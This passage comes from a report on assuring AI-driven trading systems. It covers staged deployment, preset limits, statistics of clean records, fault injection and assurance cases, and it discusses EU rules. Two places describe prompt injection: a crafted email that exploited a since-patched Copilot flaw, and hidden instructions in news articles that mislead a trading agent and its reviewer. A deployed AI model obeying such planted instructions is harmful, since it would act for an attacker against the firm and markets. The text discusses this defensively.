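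Other fields use similar stages. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest running a new system in shadow mode while a stable one stays in operation. They also give the example of a hospital that tries out an eye-disease system for six months while clinicians make every diagnosis.

The approval stages can produce misleading evidence, since a high approval rate may only mean that traders have stopped reading what they approve. Some systems cannot go through these stages. A market-making system that changes its quotes thousands of times a day, for example, would have to go straight from shadow running to autonomous execution, within very tight limits that the firm gradually widens.

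Moving back one stage can also be unsafe. If a system makes 4,000 proposals a day, traders cannot suddenly start approving each one. The firm should instead stop the system from adding risk, return it to shadow running, and decide who will manage its open positions.

Firms need some extra evidence before they let agents built on language models trade autonomously. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends judging agents on how they work as well as their results, for example by counting violated constraints and checking that the record of their steps is complete. The survey also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. One such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, let a crafted email trigger unintended behaviour without the user clicking anything. A trading agent that reads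 news has the same weakness, so a firm should test it on articles containing false instructions before letting it send orders.

### Preset limits

Article 8 of RTS 6 covers what the European Commission calls controlled deployment. Before deploying a trading algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The article gives no figures and does not require a firm to start small. The example desk could use it to build its stages, with limits like these:

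| Limit | Approval of each order | Approval of exceptions | Autonomous execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shares (companies) traded | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Order price | Within 1% of the last trade | Within 1% | Within 1% |
| Value of orders in one share per day | $0.25 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Child orders per day | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Position in one share | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
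| Total positions, long plus short | $0.5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Venues | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If every price moved 20% against the desk, it would lose $0.1 million at the first of these stages, $2 million at the second and $4 million at the third.

Starting small also costs money. Twenty orders a day at the earlier estimate of $590 each would earn about $11,800, while five positions of $0.1 million would earn about $800. If the forecasts are right, sixty days at the smaller size therefore cost the desk about $660,000 in expected profit. Starting at full size instead risks a serious fault that could cost $4 million, so the delay pays for itself only if it has at least a one-in-six chance of exposing such a fault. This is a good reason to find as many faults as possible in tests, which are much cheaper.

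An operating envelope should include market conditions, which Article 8 does not mention. For example, the desk might approve the system only while the VIX is below 30. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car approved for daylight, which monitors the light and hands control to the driver when it gets dark. The problem is harder for a trading system because market conditions can move outside the envelope overnight while the system still holds positions. Position limits therefore have to be safe outside the envelope too.

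### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system has traded for n days without a failure, meaning a day on which a fault causes a serious loss or an order outside its limits. If each day has the same probability p of a failure, and days are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

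The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Days without a failure | Highest daily failure rate | Failures per 250-day year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25 |

A year without a failure is consistent with a system that averages three failures a year. Showing that the daily failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years, without a failure. A single failure in the first 250 days raises the upper bound on the rate from 1.2% to 1.9%.

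All the orders on one day depend on the same software, data feed and market, so they count as only one test for any fault that would affect them all. For such faults, counting orders instead of days overstates the evidence. At 400 orders a day, a year's record contains 100,000 orders, and the formula would give a failure rate below 0.003% per order by treating each one as a separate test.

Days are not independent either, because turbulent days come in clusters. If the system is likely to fail only in turbulence, its record should be judged by how many turbulent episodes it has survived. A system that has survived one could still have a 95% chance of failing in the next. Han and Lin found 13 such episodes between 2012 and 2025, and even a system that survived that many could still have a failure rate of up to 21% per episode.

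Retraining weakens the evidence further. If the desk refits its model every week, the current version never has a record of more than five trading days, and even five days without a failure are consistent with a daily failure rate of up to 45%. Earlier versions' records are evidence about the current version only to the extent that the versions behave alike, so the desk should compare each refit with an approved baseline.

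A software change can immediately invalidate a system's safety record. The faulty Power Peg code in Knight's router caused no runaway orders for about seven years, or roughly 1,750 trading days. From that record, the rule of three would have put the daily failure rate below 0.2%, but that estimate stopped applying when one software change switched the code back on.

A trading record can also be used to estimate how often failures happen, but not how large the next one could be. If each failure costs the desk $5 million, a daily failure rate of 1.2% means an expected loss of $60,000 a day, about five times the $11,800 the strategy hopes to earn. If a limit outside the model reduces the cost of a failure to $500,000, the expected loss falls to $6,000 a day. The desk can install such a limit in weeks, but lowering the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold would take another nine years of trading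 without a failure.

### Planting faults on purpose

The corrupted-input tests described earlier are a form of fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. A fault that occurs once every two years will probably not appear in a 250-day record, but testers can reproduce hundreds of versions of it in an afternoon.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, show what targeted tests can find. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle by reinforcement learning. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. It narrowly met all three requirements in the developers' 1,000 random trials. A verification team, whose plan the developers could not see, then ran two more sets:

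| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. It reached the goal less often than required, though the shortfall is within the sampling error of 250 trials, and its time in unsafe zones rose by half. Even the random trials are weaker evidence than they look, because missions that average 15.5 steps could include many that exceed the limit of 20. A trading firm would make the same mistake if it compared its average daily loss with a limit that applies to each day.

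Live trading resembles the random starts, since most days are ordinary. The desk therefore needs to combine evidence from live trading and fault tests. Suppose faults occur on 1.2% of days, the highest rate consistent with a year without faults, and the controls miss 1% of them, the highest rate consistent with 300 fault tests without a miss. If faults and missed controls are independent, a fault gets past the controls on 0.012% of days, or about once in 33 years.

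That calculation fails if one cause can both produce the fault and disable the control. If a tenth of faults have such a cause, a fault gets through on 0.13% of days, or about once in three years. Adding another control that depends on the same data would barely help. Testers should therefore break each shared component in turn and watch every control that uses it.

### How assurance cases work

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is one of the best-developed methods for building an assurance case around a learned model. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages: defining the model's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification, and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and the part of the argument that explains what it supports. If verification fails, they return to an earlier stage, and they repeat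 the deployment stage for every later update.

Three parts of the method suit trading well. First, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model on data the developers have not seen. Second, the team must predict how the model could go wrong and show that the rest of the system can tolerate both bad inputs and bad outputs. Third, if components without machine learning provide a backup, the team may need less evidence about the model itself. A trading firm with a strong order gate can therefore build a good case around a model whose forecasts it only partly trusts.

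AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that someone else has set the system's safety requirements correctly. It was also written mainly for models trained once on labelled data. Imrie and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning by replacing fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and by checking sequences of actions as well as single ones. Checking sequences is useful in trading because orders that are harmless individually can together manipulate the market.

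The method requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process. A small trading desk could use a much shorter version, as long as that version keeps both the claims and the objections to them.

### A short case for the example desk

The desk's top claim could be that, inside its envelope, the system will lose no more than $5 million in a day unless prices move more than 20% against its positions, and will not trade more than 1% of any share's normal daily volume.

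Two controls outside the model limit losses. One caps total positions at $20 million, and the other blocks trades that add risk once the day's loss reaches $1 million. If $20 million of positions then moved 20% against the system, it would lose another $4 million, for a total of $5 million. A $2 million daily cap on orders in one share limits the system to 40,000 shares at $50 each, or 1% of the usual daily volume of 4 million.

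| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest objection | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order gate enforces its limits whatever the model predicts | 300 planted faults, with no order above a limit | The gate may use the same price feed as the model | An order above a limit reaches a venue |
| The desk knows its true positions | A comparison with the broker's records every minute | Both records may depend on the same fill reports | A difference that staff cannot explain within five minutes |
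| New risk stops after a $1 million loss | Monthly drills | A frozen price hides the loss | A failed drill, or an untested change to the loss calculation |
| The desk can close its positions | Tests of the fallback strategy, and positions no larger than 0.5% of daily volume | Buyers may disappear, or the exchange may halt trading | Normal volume falls by half |
| The model behaves live as it did in tests | Shadow and live records, and comparisons between versions | The records contain few turbulent days | A drift alarm, or a refit outside its tolerance |
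| The system's orders do not disrupt the market | The volume cap, and conduct tests in a simulated market | Other firms may trade the same way at the same time | An alert for self-trades or misleading orders |

The claim about the model's behaviour is the weakest, and the $5 million figure is designed not to depend on it. If the forecasts were worthless, the desk would lose money slowly, but the position cap and the freeze would still apply.

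The first and third objections are more serious because one bad price feed could defeat several controls at once. Suppose the model, the order gate and the loss calculation all use the same feed:

| Fault in the feed | Caps on value | Freeze after a $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| It shows $5 for a share that trades at $50 | Allow positions ten times too large | Triggers almost at once, because shares bought at $50 appear to have lost 90% |
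| It stays at $50 while the share falls to $45 | Still hold | Does not trigger, because the desk appears to have lost nothing |

Neither fault defeats both controls, which is a good reason to have both. But the frozen price alone could make the top claim false. If every share the desk holds had the same fault, $20 million of positions could lose $2 million while the screen showed no loss, and the system would keep trading. Each share it bought at $45 would appear to have made an immediate $5 profit.

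The simplest remedy for the first fault is to cap the number of shares as well as their value, since counting shares doesn't require a price. To fix the second, the loss calculation needs another price source, with an automatic freeze if the two sources disagree. Two suppliers may still take their prices from the same exchange, so testers should also try the case where both prices are wrong.

Models and controls can share other weaknesses. An engineer who misunderstands a rule may write the same mistake into both the strategy and its tests. A hidden instruction in a news article could mislead both a trading agent and the language model that reviews its orders.

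A single firm can't answer the last row's objection well, because its desk can keep its own orders small but can't see whether 50 others are about to sell the same shares. An accurate case would limit the claim to disruption that the desk causes on its own.

### The annual self-assessment

The closest thing to an assurance case that RTS 6 requires is the yearly self-assessment and validation report under Article 9. The report must cover the firm's algorithms and strategies, how it approves them, its plans for business continuity, and its overall compliance. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff. Internal audit, if the firm has one, reviews the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies.

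ESMA expects firms to report, article by article, whether they comply with RTS 6. National regulators should also look at how the report deals with AI. The article-by-article format makes gaps in compliance easy to find, but it does not require a firm to combine its evidence into a single claim about how much a system could lose. The example desk could correctly report that it has price collars, position limits and a kill function without noticing that a frozen price would make several of them unreliable.

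A firm also has to update an assurance case as soon as one of its assumptions fails, whereas a self-assessment can be almost a year old. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's 2025 review, reports that some firms relied on outdated documents or left out areas such as IT outsourcing and staff training. The best firms kept detailed inventories of each algorithm's purpose, owner, venues and risk settings, but others could not identify who was responsible for operating an algorithm. A firm without that information cannot reliably say which stage each of its systems has reached.

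A firm could attach a short assurance case for each autonomous system to its annual report and update the case with each material change. RTS 6 already requires firms to record much of the information they would need, such as who made and approved each material change.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans the most dangerous uses and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Because algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, a firm can move a trading system from advice to autonomous execution without that assessment.

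A system intended to deal directly with people, such as an agent that takes clients' orders by chat, may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules. Some simple models may not count as AI. FMSB cites European Commission guidelines that exclude systems used to speed up long-established optimisation methods, such as linear regression.

### Are the present rules enough?

FMSB argues that they are, at least for current uses, because they apply to any technique and keep the main controls outside the AI. It also warns that a legal boundary between AI and other methods would be artificial and could soon be out of date. The argument is strong for order checks and position limits, since a $20 million cap works equally well on a regression and a neural network.

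FMSB's own example of two dealers with reinforcement-learning agents fits that argument less well. FMSB concedes that this much autonomy "would create challenges in the existing regulatory framework" over how to test a system and whether its controls are reasonably designed. The US market access rule also requires controls to be "reasonably designed", so the difficulty affects whether a firm could show that it complies. FMSB adds that systemic risks could grow if a system ran without human supervision or if AI became part of the controls, but says neither happens in wholesale markets today.

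ESMA's description of the market, published in the same month as FMSB's, is less reassuring. ESMA says some firms use advanced AI, which can include reinforcement learning and generative models, to produce signals that conventional algorithms trade on, "often directly with no human intervention". The two bodies may be describing the same systems, with FMSB stressing that traders supervise them and can interrupt them, and ESMA that nobody has to act before an order goes out. By the stages above, a system that can send orders without human action has reached autonomous execution, even if people watch it closely.

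ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but its briefing applies the existing articles on self-assessment and staff knowledge to AI rather than calling for a new law. That supports FMSB's view that the framework can adapt. The broader case for change rests on the Bank of England's concern about agents' combined effect on markets, which rules for individual firms do not address.

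The present rules already require the most important controls for a single firm. Their main weakness is that they barely specify how much evidence is enough. RTS 6 requires firms to use testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but no finite set of tests can ensure this for a complex learned model. RTS 6 also sets no minimum for live experience or for testing with planted faults, and no maximum for the loss a system could cause.

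Regulators could fill that gap by asking firms to state, in the annual self-assessment, each autonomous system's operating envelope, its largest plausible loss, the failures that could affect several of its controls at once, and the events that would return it to an earlier stage. This would be better than requiring a fixed number of incident-free days, which firms could collect in quiet markets before retraining the model. ESMA could probably recommend this in guidance without new legislation. It would mean more work for small firms, so it makes sense to start with systems that send orders without human approval and could lose a large share of a firm's capital.
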